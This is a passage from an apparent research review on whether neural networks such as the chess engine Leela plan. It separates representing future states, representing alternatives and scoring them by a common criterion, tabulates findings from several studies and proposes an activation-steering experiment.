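Three findings are easy to confuse in these studies: that a network represents a future state, that it represents alternatives, and that it scores the alternatives by a common criterion.

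A network can represent a future state without searching. The lookup program has a whole route in its table before it makes the first turn. Changing the fifth turn in the table would change the route the program takes, even though it only ever looks up one route.

A network can also represent alternatives without evaluating them in the same way. Let *vᵢ* be the score of candidate *cᵢ* in problem *x*. Here are two ways to get it:

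*vᵢ* = *V*(*cᵢ*, *x*)

*vᵢ* = *sᵢ*(*x*)

In the generate-and-evaluate template, one function *V* scores every candidate. In the other arrangement, each candidate has its own scoring rule *sᵢ*, as in the animal-labeling network, which computes separate sums for "dog" and "bear". Candidates compete for the highest score in both cases, so competition alone doesn't show that they share a criterion.

| Study | Does the network represent future states? | Does it represent alternatives? | Does it score them by a common criterion? |
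|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | Not tested | An outside program lists them | Yes, but in separate passes that the program runs |
| Jenner and colleagues | Yes, and uses them | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cruz | Yes, weakly up to the seventh move | Yes, two lines | Not shown |
| Lin and colleagues | In some examples | Yes, several moves | Not shown |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Yes, even when it chooses wrongly | Different moves lead at different layers | It has a value output, but its choice can contradict it |
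| Bush and colleagues | Yes, and uses them | Examples of revised plans | Suggestive examples only |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Yes, and uses them | Yes, rival routes | Partly: routes compete by strength, without a separate score |
| Ma and Rui | Rhymes in all three families, used at the line break in one model | Not tested | Not tested |

Leela complicates the distinction because its last step applies the same weights to every pair of squares. Formally, one function scores all the moves, but its designers built the network to do this. It is unclear what the earlier layers pass to that function. They might supply estimates of where each move leads, or only the strengths of separate rules such as "give check".

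An experiment could help to show whether Leela scores lines by a common criterion or uses separate rules. Suppose researchers found an activation that seemed to represent the value of winning a rook, and increased it. If Leela uses a common criterion, every line that wins a rook should become more attractive, whichever piece captures it and whether the capture comes on the first move or the third. If it uses separate rules, many of those lines should be unaffected. In the nearest existing result, Sandmann and colleagues made the network play more boldly across thousands of puzzles by adjusting its activations in one direction. But a general preference for checks and captures would also explain that, even if the network didn't evaluate the positions that follow.
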